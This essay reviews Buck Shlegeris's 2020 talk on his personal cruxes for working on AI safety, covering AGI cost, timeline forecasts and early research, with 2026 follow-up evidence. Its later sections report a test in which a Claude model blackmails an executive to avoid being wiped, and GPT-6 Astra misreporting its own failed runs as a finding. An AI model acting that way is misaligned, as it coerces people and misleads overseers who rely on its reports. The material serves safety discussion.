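# Buck Shlegeris's "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety"

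## The talk and what it means by a crux

*My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020) is the edited transcript of a talk that Buck Shlegeris gave to the Stanford Effective Altruism club on 19 January 2020. He set out five beliefs that kept him working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. He called each belief a crux, meaning that he would change his decision to work on AI safety if he came to think the belief was false. The transcript went up on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 February 2020.

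Effective altruism is a social movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Shlegeris went to the Stanford club every Sunday in 2015. By 2020 he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Shortly after becoming MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares wrote in *I am Nate Soares AMA* that it studies the technical problems of long-term AI safety. (An AMA, "ask me anything", is a written question-and-answer session.) In his own AMA in November 2019, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. The outreach included teaching classes on AI risk at workshops. The technical work was mostly private because MIRI did not publish that research by default.

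A transcription service typed up the talk, and Shlegeris then edited the text heavily with Linchuan Zhang and Rob Bensinger for style and clarity and, in his words, "to occasionally have me say smarter things than I actually said". He and Zhang later added notes, some of which correct him. The text is therefore a better guide to what he would stand behind in February 2020 than to what the students heard in January. In the preface, he predicts that within a year he will think many of the things in the talk are dumb.

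The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the post first place and $750 in the EA Forum Prize for February 2020. Five judges voted, and one of them, Aaron Gertler, explained in his own name that when a writer lays out his cruxes, readers can more easily find where they disagree with him and which points most need discussion. Gertler was praising Shlegeris's way of arguing, which leaves open whether the five beliefs are true.

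### A belief that would change the decision

The EA Forum's wiki entry *Crux* defines a crux for a view as any belief the view depends on, so that a person who lost the belief would no longer hold the view. The entry cites Shlegeris's talk for its example, someone in AI safety who would move to another problem if they stopped believing that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. On this definition, a crux is necessary to the view but may not be enough to establish it. Someone with five cruxes for a decision would change the decision if they stopped believing any one of them.

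Many persuasive reasons fail that test. Shlegeris mentions an estimate that renting as much computing power as a human brain uses would cost about $6 an hour. The figure supports his expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans do, would not stay too expensive to run. But he immediately adds that his expectation does not rest on the figure. He would find it amazing if evolution had hit on a method vastly cheaper than anything engineers could build. Refuting the $6 estimate would therefore remove one reason for his expectation without changing it.

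People in an argument often blur this difference, sometimes on purpose. Duncan Sabien, who taught the idea of a crux at workshops, notes in *Double Crux* that someone who wants to win may hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time refuting the others.

A crux also differs from a premise chosen to persuade an audience. An advocate looks for premises the listeners already accept, whether or not the advocate's own view depends on them. Shlegeris told the students that he would give the argument "that compels me", not one that should compel them or anyone else. That other people might be unmoved is therefore no objection to the talk, but it would be a serious objection if he would keep the same job after giving up one of the five beliefs. Cruxes can also differ between colleagues. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, commented under the post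 that only the first two of the five would be cruxes for him.

The word "crux" came into this circle through a conversation method called "double crux". The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, published a long description of it by Sabien. Suppose two people disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second statement on which they also disagree and which would decide the question for both of them. The statement might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other by their clothes. If the supporter would give up on uniforms if this were false, and the opponent would accept them if it were true, they have found a double crux. CFAR counts this as progress even before anyone settles the statement, because the two now agree on what evidence would decide the matter.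 Ideally, the statement is also more concrete than the original disagreement and easier to check.

Shlegeris uses half of this method, searching only his own beliefs, with no particular opponent. In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) made the well-known criticism that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ, because a consideration may be decisive for only one party, or the two may disagree only about how much it weighs. This doesn't apply to Shlegeris, because nobody else needs to share his cruxes. A related worry still applies, which is that if someone bases a belief on many considerations, none of them decisive, an honest search will turn up very few cruxes. The LessWrong wiki entry *Crux*, by Rob Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, allows for this with a softer definition, in which changing one's mind about a crux need only change one's mind "a lot" about the belief it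 supports.

Shlegeris's belief that AGI will come before whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) fits the definition of a crux. He said that if he thought emulation was coming sooner, he would "de-prioritize" AI safety work, because AGI would matter much less in a world that already had emulations. Zhang added in the comments that making emulations safe would be a different technical problem, because researchers could draw on introspection and the psychology literature. One listener asked whether Shlegeris expected emulation within 20 years. He did not, and the number was hypothetical, since someone can call a belief a crux while being quite sure of it.

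The word "de-prioritize" leaves room for work to fall in priority and still be the best thing a person could do, so losing a belief overturns the decision only if some alternative is then better. Shlegeris had at least one alternative, since he said in the questions after the talk that he could do full-time movement-building for effective altruism instead.

### Why a persuasive argument was not enough

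Shlegeris first came across the case for AI safety online when he was about 15, and it convinced him. He recalls the argument roughly as follows. Powerful AI systems would make the world very different. Nobody knows how to align them, meaning how to get them to pursue what their designers or users intend. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead it to kill everyone, so some people should research alignment. His understanding stayed at about that level until a few years before the talk.

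He calls this a heuristic argument, meaning that it is suggestive but leaves out steps without showing where. If AI were 500 years away and emulation or nanotechnology were 20 years away, he says, nobody should be working on AI safety now, yet nothing in the argument he had accepted addresses timing. He recommends an end-to-end story, which lists every step from a person's own work to a good outcome and puts a question mark against each step they can't justify. He accepts a justification as weak as "other people in the movement seem smart and they think so", as long as the person writes it down.

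He returned to the subject four months later in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), which lists three objections his younger self could not have answered: AI systems might gain power gradually, some other upheaval might come first, and useful technical work might be impossible until people know more about how AGI will be built. He believes all three have pretty good answers. He regrets having mistaken a sketch of an argument for a proof, but not having been convinced so quickly, since he still held the conclusion ten years later. People who make that mistake, he writes, repeat the argument where it is not relevant and fail to notice when a counterargument ought to change their minds. He mentions asking an AI safety researcher how a project would make powerful systems easier to align if it went as well as possible, and finding that the researcher had not really thought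 about it.

Shlegeris takes his model for doing better from Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Someone writing a long proof in Lean often wants to know whether the overall structure works before filling in the details. The keyword "sorry" allows this by making Lean treat a step as proved and check the rest. A user can start with one "sorry" for the entire theorem, break it into three steps with a "sorry" for each, and then replace these one at a time with real proofs. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes the keyword as a temporary placeholder. Lean issues a warning whenever a proof contains a "sorry", and it has a command for checking whether a finished theorem still depends on one.

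In an argument about a career, a "sorry" is an entry such as "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher who has written on the risks of AI). Shlegeris says that a person who writes this down can go on believing exactly what they did before, but they now know what sort of news should change their mind. Here, it would be news that Bostrom had changed his mind, or that his judgement on such questions was poor.

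The comparison is useful, but it makes the career argument look more rigorous than it is. Lean checks that the steps, if granted, yield the theorem, and it flags every gap the user has left. A person with an end-to-end story has no such checker, so the list may be missing a step that its author never thought of, which is what went wrong with the argument Shlegeris accepted at 15. He names another limit himself. In real life he often thinks it better to weigh many arguments than to attempt one complete calculation, and he may change his mind about a single argument while his larger beliefs move slowly.

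That remark seems to conflict with a talk built on five beliefs that must all hold, but the two are compatible if the beliefs are few and each rests on several arguments. Shlegeris has several arguments for expecting AGI fairly soon, for instance, and his case depends on that belief but not much on any one of the arguments. A critic who defeats one argument therefore has not yet refuted a crux, and has to ask how well the remaining arguments support the belief.

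### Two ways to listen

Before discussing his cruxes, Shlegeris suggested to the students two ways of listening to a talk by someone who thinks about AI risk for a living. They could try to learn the speaker's views well enough to predict his answer to a new question. Shlegeris does this with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, whose opinions he finds worth knowing even when he doesn't know the reasons behind them. Or they could ignore the speaker's overall views, judge each argument separately, and keep any that they would have found solid had they thought of it themselves. The second approach can be useful even to a listener who assumes that the speaker is "probably" an idiot.

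He did not tell them always to do one or the other, and in the May post he gives lack of time as a reason to use both. He also links the scrap-parts approach to CFAR's habit of looking for cruxes. He says such a conversation "fails gracefully" when the other person turns out to know far more, because each side is asking what would change its own mind. Later in 2020 he leaned further towards independent judgement. In *How I think students should orient to AI* (2020), a separate talk to a student conference, he argued that students can and should try to assess the arguments and the safety proposals for themselves.

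### One person's job, and the five beliefs

Adam Shimi, commenting on the day the transcript appeared, pointed out an unstated assumption about priority. Shlegeris was asking whether AI safety is the best thing one person could do, rather than whether anybody should do it. Shimi gave the example of pure mathematics, which would never come first on a list of urgent problems, although physics and computer science have depended on it. If everyone worked only on the top item, there would be no mathematicians. Shlegeris replied that the point about priority was good, but he was unsure about the claim for mathematics.

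Shlegeris's answers in the question period support Shimi's point. He said he reasons as he does in the talk when he asks whether to leave his job for a different one, and he denied that MIRI chooses its research this way. Whether he should work on AI safety and whether anyone should can have very different answers. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, wrote that even at a 2% chance of transformative AI within 50 years, he would want perhaps 20 to 30 people working on the problem if he were in charge of the movement's resources. At those odds, Shlegeris might well have left the field even though it would still have been right for somebody to stay.

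Much of what follows depends on two definitions. When a student asked what he meant by AGI, Shlegeris said it was a thing that can do "all the kind of smart stuff that humans do". In the comments, Denise Melchin saw a problem with the word "all", since an AI that was far better than people at half of all tasks and bad at the rest would not qualify, yet might change the world just as much.

Shlegeris used "big deal" to mean an event so disruptive that it is not worth making concrete plans for what comes after it. For example, someone who knew that aliens would invade in a year would have no use for a five-year plan. The event can be good or bad, so nuclear war counts and very powerful genetic engineering might too. Shimi doubted that planning would break down so completely. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* starts from a world of brain emulations and reasons about it in detail, and Shimi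 thought that looking past a big deal might only mean growing uncertainty. This is partly compatible with Shlegeris's definition, which rules out specific plans but allows informed guesses.

With those terms in place, the five cruxes are:

1. AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world much like the present one.
2. AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and before any other big deal.
3. People can do good by working on the technical problems of AGI ahead of time.
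4. The people who build AGI will put good alignment solutions to use, or at least might.
5. Shlegeris's own research is of the useful kind.

Shah's draft summary stated the third crux as the claim that people both can and need to think ahead. Shlegeris asked him to weaken this, since Shlegeris was claiming only that thinking ahead is possible and potentially valuable, even though others might try to work everything out later. The fourth crux came up when a student objected that discoveries do no good unless somebody adopts them, and Shlegeris agreed to call that a crux. He gave a confidence figure for each of the five. He could offer the students almost no argument for the fifth, because the research was private and he had chosen his own projects mostly out of trust in Soares.

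## Would AGI transform the world, and is it likely to come soon and first?

The first crux is that if AGI appeared in a world much like the present one, it would be a big deal. Shlegeris thought this fairly clear, because people have arranged the world to suit what they want, and a very intelligent machine might rearrange it to suit something else. A student suggested that an AGI might refuse to help anyone but also have no interest in doing harm, in which case little would change. Shlegeris thought that possible but unlikely. The objection he took most seriously was his own, that he had not said how much the AGI would cost.

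### What an hour of thinking costs

Shlegeris asked the students to imagine a machine that can do all the intellectual work a person can, and then to vary the price of an hour's worth of human work from it. He thought the machine would hardly matter at $500,000 an hour, which is roughly the most anyone earns. A well-trained knowledge worker in a rich country costs about $100 an hour, and at that price he expected life to get "pretty interesting". At $10 he thought the effects would be wild, and at $1 absurd.

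He also had a reason to expect the first AGI to be expensive. When the cost of doing something valuable falls steadily, people tend to start doing it when it costs about as much as it is worth, so the earliest users make little profit. There might then be a period in which AGI existed but changed little, with its length depending on how fast the price fell. As an exercise, he suggested starting at $10,000 an hour and halving the price every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law for computer chips. The price would reach $100 after 6.6 halvings, or about 10 years, then $10 after about 15 years and $1 after about 20. He guessed that the price might fall much faster than this, from far too expensive to very cheap within a couple of years, at something like a factor of ten a year or even more.

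The estimate that computing power equal to a brain's would cost $6 an hour comes from a rough calculation. The brain's components are noisy, so the strength with which a synapse fires is probably accurate to no more than about three decimal places. That limits how much useful computation the brain can be doing, and the cost of renting that much comes from a cloud provider's price list. Shlegeris called the result an uncertain median guess. If it is anywhere near right, people lack AGI mainly because they don't know how to build it, not because it would be too expensive to run. He expected training the system to account for most of the expense.

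Denise Melchin noted that the effect of her hypothetical AI, superb at half of all tasks and bad at the rest, would also depend on its cost. A note in the transcript gives Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition would cover Melchin's AI. But adopting it makes the first crux true by definition, so the only remaining doubt is when such an AI will arrive.

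Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought the price argument and the rest of the talk were about different things. Cheap AGI matters because people would use so much of it, whereas the research Shlegeris defends is about the danger from the first AGI, which may be a single very expensive system. Nanda's best guess was that the first crux is a reason to prioritize AGI over other subjects and is unrelated to how severe the threat is.

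He is mostly right. AGI could be a big deal in a good or bad way, and an argument about wages can't establish which. But the price of AGI has some bearing on how dangerous it would be. Shlegeris remarked that nobody could run a ruinously expensive AGI long enough for anything bad to happen. Nanda also expected an expensive AGI to be safer, since people would put a lot of thought into a single $100 billion project and much less into something cheap and ubiquitous.

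### AI labour in 2026

The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, put the cost of running it in September 2026 at just under $6 an hour. The model produced 33 tokens (fragments of words) a second at a maximum price of $50 per million tokens, which comes to $5.94 an hour. This matches Shlegeris's $6 only by coincidence, because he was pricing hardware equal to a brain, while this is the price of one AI agent's output. The newsletter's larger jobs often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. For comparison, it put the cost of a junior AI engineer at $200 to $1,000 a day.

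Prices have also fallen much faster than in the 18-month exercise. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, $10,000 would become $10 in under three years instead of 15. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. By mid-2026, a newer OpenAI model reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. The trend is close to Shlegeris's guess of tenfold a year, although his guess was about the cost of AGI rather than of benchmark scores.

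An AI model that can work for an hour may not produce work an employer would accept. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Staff now partly automate that step. The next month, Hong (2026) tested the successors of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and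 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard for employees.

These systems look much like the lopsided AI Melchin described. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but could not produce a usable research plan. A firm that uses it has to pay someone to find and fix its mistakes, so the full cost of a finished task is more than $6 an hour, and for some tasks the checking may cost more than having a person do the work.

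For the first crux, this is good evidence that price will not hold AGI back for long. If a model that met the employee standard cost about as much to run as today's models, its price would start in the range Shlegeris called wild, without an expensive decade first. Supply would also be large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run enough frontier agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees, if there is demand for them. The first AGI could still be expensive for a while if it needed far more computing per task than current models.

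### What else might come first

The second crux is that AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years and before any other big deal. Shlegeris and the students listed other things that might come first, and he ranked them by how likely they were to make this claim false. Biosecurity risks ranked highest. Stable dystopias, nuclear or great-power war, and whole-brain emulation shared second place, followed by climate change, then supervolcanoes and asteroids. By a stable dystopia he meant something like an empire with an immortal ruler, perfect surveillance and reliable lie detection, all of which might be a lot easier to achieve than AGI. He put natural disasters last because the Earth's history contains only a couple of events that would have killed everyone. He left genetic engineering out of the ranking, saying he didn't want to discuss it just then.

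His main reason for expecting AGI sooner was that many people have the job of building powerful machine-learning systems, while very few are trying to work out how to kill everyone with a bioweapon. He could imagine a world in which no very smart person ever devoted their life to developing such a weapon, but not one in which nobody tried to build powerful machine-learning systems. This is a decent argument about deliberate attacks, but it is weaker for an accidental laboratory release or a war that starts by miscalculation, since neither requires anyone to intend it.

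The 50-year limit comes from what Shlegeris thought his own work could achieve. He said that even if the world stayed much the same for a century, it would be really hard to do research now that improved a single event 50 years away. If he had learned that AGI could not arrive within that time, he would have rethought his life plans. Researchers who hope to help by building up a lasting field can look further ahead. One commenter put the threshold for giving up the crux because of timing alone somewhere below a 10% chance of transformative AI in 50 years. By that standard, a person can accept the crux while thinking AGI will probably take more than 50 years.

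### Forecasting from failure alone

Shlegeris's first estimate of when AGI will arrive used Laplace's law of succession, a rule for the chance that something happens on the next try, given only how often it has happened before. He asked the students to imagine that God draws a ball from an urn every year, and that researchers get AGI if the ball is white. The share of white balls, θ, is unknown. The rule starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first draw.

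For a known θ, the chance of n black balls in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaged over all the values of θ, that comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m black balls in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that another m years go by without AGI, given that n already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m years is therefore

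1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

and for the next year alone it is 1/(n + 2).

Shlegeris counted 60 years of failure to build AGI, which gives a 1 in 62 chance of success in the following year. The formula gives a 45% chance over 50 years, slightly more than the "around 40%" in the talk. The chance reaches 50% after about as many more years as the search has lasted so far.

A student objected that drawing once a year was arbitrary, and that God might as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris answered that with shorter steps, each draw is less likely to succeed but there are more of them. He was right in this case, because switching to monthly draws, with n = 720 and m = 600, only changes the answer from 45.0% to 45.4%. As the steps shrink further, it approaches 50/110, or 45.5%.

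He then supposed instead that God draws each time a researcher finishes a year of thinking about AI. This gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time the total number of researcher-years has doubled, which he thought would take 10 years or less because the field had grown so much. The version he found most compelling counted smart 18-year-olds who decide to go into AI research, and he guessed there were ten times as many of them as a decade before. He also mentioned models based on when there will be enough computing power to train a neural network the size of a human brain or genome. From all this, he put the chance of AGI within 50 years at about 70%.

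Shlegeris introduced the 70% as how confident he was feeling that day, and no formula produces it. It falls between the results of his models. Over 50 years, Laplace's law gives 45% when applied to calendar years and 97% when applied to researcher-years, if the total of researcher-years doubles every ten years.

### The trouble with the prior

The commenter omernev made two objections to this. One is that 60 observations are too few to outweigh the prior, so the prior determines the answer. The decision depends on whether the chance of AGI within 50 years is substantial or negligible, say below 0.1%. A uniform prior, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, gives the negligible option a probability of about 0.002%, and 60 years of failure raise this only to about 0.12%. Someone who started out thinking that AGI might well be out of reach would draw a very different conclusion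 from the same 60 years.

The other objection builds on a student's joke about summoning demons. Shlegeris said people have tried that for some 5,000 years, so the rule gives it a low chance of success. But omernev had just thought of a new demon, which nobody had tried to summon before this year. The table applies the formula to these cases and to nuclear war.

| Event | Failed tries | Chance within 50 years |
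|---|---|---|
| AGI, one try a year | 60 | 45% |
| Nuclear war, one try a year | 80 | 38% |
| Summoning any demon | 5,000 | 1% |
| Summoning the new demon | 1 | 96% |

The last two rows contradict each other, since anyone who summoned the new demon would have summoned a demon. In another of omernev's examples, Alfred Hitchcock made *Psycho* (1960) to hypnotise its viewers and take over the world. The takeover hasn't happened in 60 years, so it comes out exactly as likely as AGI. A plot that requires Hitchcock, the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird* and the inventor of the Etch A Sketch all to succeed comes out equally likely.

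Shlegeris had defended the rule more modestly in the talk, as a way to limit how wrong a forecaster can be. His example was a person who gives even odds of nuclear war with China within three years. He said that person should ask whether the next three years are so different from all the others since the bomb. With his figure of 80 years, the rule gives under 4%. A student replied that the rule sets no strict limit, because a forecaster can choose a prior to get any result. Shlegeris answered that people who use the rule seem to be less foolish in practice, though he had no data.

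The rule works well enough as a check on alarm about something with a long record. But it gives nuclear war and AGI nearly the same chance of happening within 50 years, so we can't use it to tell which will come first.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair the method for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He shared omernev's complaint about the first year, and he showed that the choice of time step does matter early on. At the start of AI research in 1956, Laplace's law would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years with yearly trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Davidson instead sets the chance of success on the first trial by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took. If that chance is 1/N, in his preferred version the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's law is the special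 case where N is 2.

Davidson thought N should be between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. For Shlegeris's question, with 60 failures and 50 years to go, an N of 300 gives 12% instead of 45%, while 100 gives 24% and 1,000 gives 5%. Davidson also ran versions that count researcher-years or computing power, which gave higher probabilities, and he gave some weight to AGI being impossible. Combining all this, he estimated the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's law, and about 20% by 2100.

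Someone has to pick N by judgement, and Davidson said his reference classes were weak evidence. A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining his method, went further and denied that a "first trial" of building AGI means anything definite. Still, the repair shows how much of the 45% came from the uniform prior. Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out evidence of how close researchers are to AGI, and anyone who wants to defend a figure like 70% has to get most of it from that evidence.

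### Forecasts in late 2026

There is much more such evidence than in 2020, but forecasters still disagree by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give some of the shortest forecasts. On 10 November 2026 they all expected that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 would bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

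Their views have changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

A panel of experts and experienced forecasters convened by the Forecasting Research Institute is far more cautious. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050 in a survey that closed in May 2026. Its definition was demanding, requiring AGI to outperform top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost at most five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction.

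The panel's date may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Forecasters with the best records on geopolitics were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores can still be right that the last part of a job is hard to automate, as Epoch's rejected tasks suggest.

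The disagreement matters less for Shlegeris's decision than it seems to. His 50-year window ends in 2070, and a median of 2050 implies a better than even chance of AGI by then, far above the 10% threshold. The researcher-year model, whose estimate of 10 years or less he called "insane", now looks less strange.

An early arrival also makes AGI more likely to come first, because it leaves less time for something else to transform the world. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, and from that record Laplace's law gives about a 1% chance of nuclear war in 2027 and a 23% chance by the end of 2050. Someone who accepts the panel's date therefore has much more reason than Lifland to worry that something else will come first.

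## Can early safety research help, and will its results be used?

The fact that AGI might come soon is a reason to start on safety now only if researchers can do something useful before it exists. Shlegeris's third crux is that they can. He told the students that this claim was "kind of sketchy" and that people didn't push back on it enough, and he started with two arguments against it.

### Problems that solve themselves

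Suppose someone warns that most designs for a spaceship to Mars don't carry enough food, and wants to start research now so that the crew won't starve. Shlegeris thought this would be silly, because nobody boarding the ship wants to starve. He also saw no need to prepare for cars with a gun in the steering wheel that shoots the driver, since nobody would buy one. He called this a really good default argument. Anyone who thinks AI safety needs early work has to explain how it differs from these cases.

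In the comments, Adam Shimi suggested that people will deal with the food and the guns because they have personal and economic reasons to, the problem is obvious to anyone who meets it, and they can still fix it at that point. He doubted that all three conditions hold for AGI.

In his reply, Shlegeris conceded a lot to the default argument. He thought the incentives were fairly good, since basically nobody wants to kill everyone and an AI that isn't aligned with its users is much less useful to them. But developers might have strong incentives to be reckless and release systems quickly. He also thought alignment problems might be fairly obvious, especially if AI improved gradually and weaker systems did some limited damage first. People could then put more effort into aligning stronger systems, and he hoped they would lose little by having waited. Much of this depends on how fast AI improves.

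Something like this has happened on a small scale. In a fictional test scenario, a Claude model learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. A weaker system misbehaved visibly, and its developer responded before the behaviour could do catastrophic harm.

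But developers can also make an obvious problem less obvious. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer account of the same work, warns against training a model on scenarios that closely resemble the test. In their experiments, this reduced blackmail in the test but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. A developer who relied on such training would no longer see the warning in the test, even though most of the problem remained.

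### The record of thinking ahead

Shlegeris's other argument against early work was that thinking ahead is very hard. He could name only one case of people solving a technical problem some 20 years before it arrived. Cryptographers had designed encryption that would resist quantum computers, which could break the methods in common use. He suspected that they did it because they were "crypto nerds" who enjoyed theoretical puzzles, rather than to be helpful. A student added that the cryptographers had an easier task, because they at least had a definition of a quantum computer.

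Shlegeris was probably too cynical about the cryptographers' motive, though they may well have enjoyed the puzzles too. Bernstein and Lange's website *Post-quantum cryptography* (2019) describes a scenario in which someone announces a large quantum computer in fifteen years. It lists what users would still need, such as protocols, working software and knowledge of safe key sizes, and invites cryptographers to a conference to work these out "before somebody builds a quantum computer".

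The work has also been useful. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) reports that quantum-resistant encryption already protects over two-thirds of browser traffic to the internet company's network. US federal agencies must adopt this encryption for their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030, and quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031. The government's standards institute says these dates "leave little margin", according to Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026).

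One success is limited evidence. Seven weeks after Shlegeris posted the transcript, the research group AI Impacts published a wider search, *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). Its main author, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 leads, including the year 2000 computer bug and a fungus that threatens bananas. He scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how severe and how novel the threat was and whether the solution required a complex prediction. He gave the most weight to how many years ahead people had acted and how little feedback they had while working.

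Korzekwa found no clear example of foresight. No case scored higher than the 7.24 he gave Leó Szilárd, the physicist who tried in the 1930s to keep work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, and Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop quantum-resistant cryptography, scored 6.80. Both were among six cases he thought deserved further study. The scores are rough, and for more than half the cases his high estimate exceeded Szilárd's score. After 45 minutes, he still couldn't score a 2006 conference on quantum-resistant cryptography.

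This is only weak evidence against the third crux. Many cases scored low because people received useful feedback along the way, which doesn't mean that their early work failed. Even Switzerland's plan to defend itself from the Alps, which seems impossible to rehearse, benefited from watching other countries' wars. Korzekwa saw two possible readings: feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case AI researchers will get some too, or AI may be a rare case in which they have to succeed the first time. The blackmail test supports the more hopeful reading for today's models, but it can't settle which reading is right for a system so powerful that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure.

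### Easier versions of the problem

Shlegeris proposed doing research on machines that nobody can describe yet by studying relaxations, meaning easier versions of the problem. He imagined being given an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive. It could run any machine-learning algorithm, or search all possible programs for the one that scores best on some measure. He still didn't know how he would use it to make a drug for a particular disease. He also wasn't quite sure how to use it to make a million dollars safely on the stock market, though he was fairly optimistic about working that out.

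Aligning a real system can't be easier than solving the easy version of the problem. If researchers solve the easy version, part of the solution may carry over to real systems, and if they can't, they learn that they are in trouble.

Another relaxation assumes a perfect function approximator, an idealised neural network that learns extremely well from labelled examples. A student asked whether the problem would remain if people could understand this network as easily as a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Shlegeris said it would, because people would still have to specify the right goal, which is called outer alignment. He was already assuming away inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal it was trained on. One student suggested a relaxation in which the AGI is a human. Shlegeris thought this went too far, because most humans aren't going to try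 to kill you.

Any solution to the real problem also solves a relaxed version of it, but studying the relaxed version may not be the best way to find that solution. Suppose someone aligns a language model by a method that works because the model has read a great deal of human writing. Given the same data, the method would also run on the infinitely fast computer, so it would solve the relaxed problem too. But researchers would be more likely to discover it by experimenting with language models than by thinking about infinitely fast computers.

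Most of Shlegeris's confidence in early work came from an analogy with computer security. He imagined an operating system for a satellite that carries nuclear weapons and will stay in orbit for 40 years, where nobody can change its software. The designers can't leave security until the end, because early decisions about how to write the software make it drastically easier or harder to prove the system secure. They need to know how to build a secure system before they start the difficult engineering.

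Kutasov and colleagues found some evidence that the order of work matters for AI too. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These versions behaved better at the start of this second stage than a version not trained on the documents, and they stayed ahead throughout. However, the rewards in this experiment were also designed to make the model harmless.

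Shlegeris also gave what he called "lame" reasons for starting early. He said many safety researchers think that work done in the year someone builds AGI will be five or ten times as important as work done now, but that more people will be able to do that later work if the field trains them in advance. Shimi added that most breakthroughs build on decades of quieter research. A student warned that a movement that starts too soon and fizzles out may be harder to revive when it matters.

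### Details that nobody could know in advance

Matthew Barnett objected that safety engineering usually depends on small details, which engineers can't know until they have the design. A relaxation removes those details. He knew of no real system that people had made safe by extensive abstract reasoning beforehand. He thought that even in computer security, people could have developed the mathematics alongside the computers, and that attackers usually exploit something other than a conceptual mistake.

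As a test, he also imagined asking people in 2010 to describe the AI of 2020. Most of their answers would have been little help in aligning the systems that people actually built. To think that researchers in 2020 could do better, one has to believe that AGI was conceptually closer to them than 2020's AI had been to people in 2010.

The blackmail case supports Barnett's argument, because nobody could have worked out the cause or the fix in 2020 by studying an idealised neural network. Kutasov and colleagues traced the behaviour largely to a gap in the training data. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat, but in the test the model was working on its own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations improved the model's behaviour, even though it never needed the tools in those conversations.

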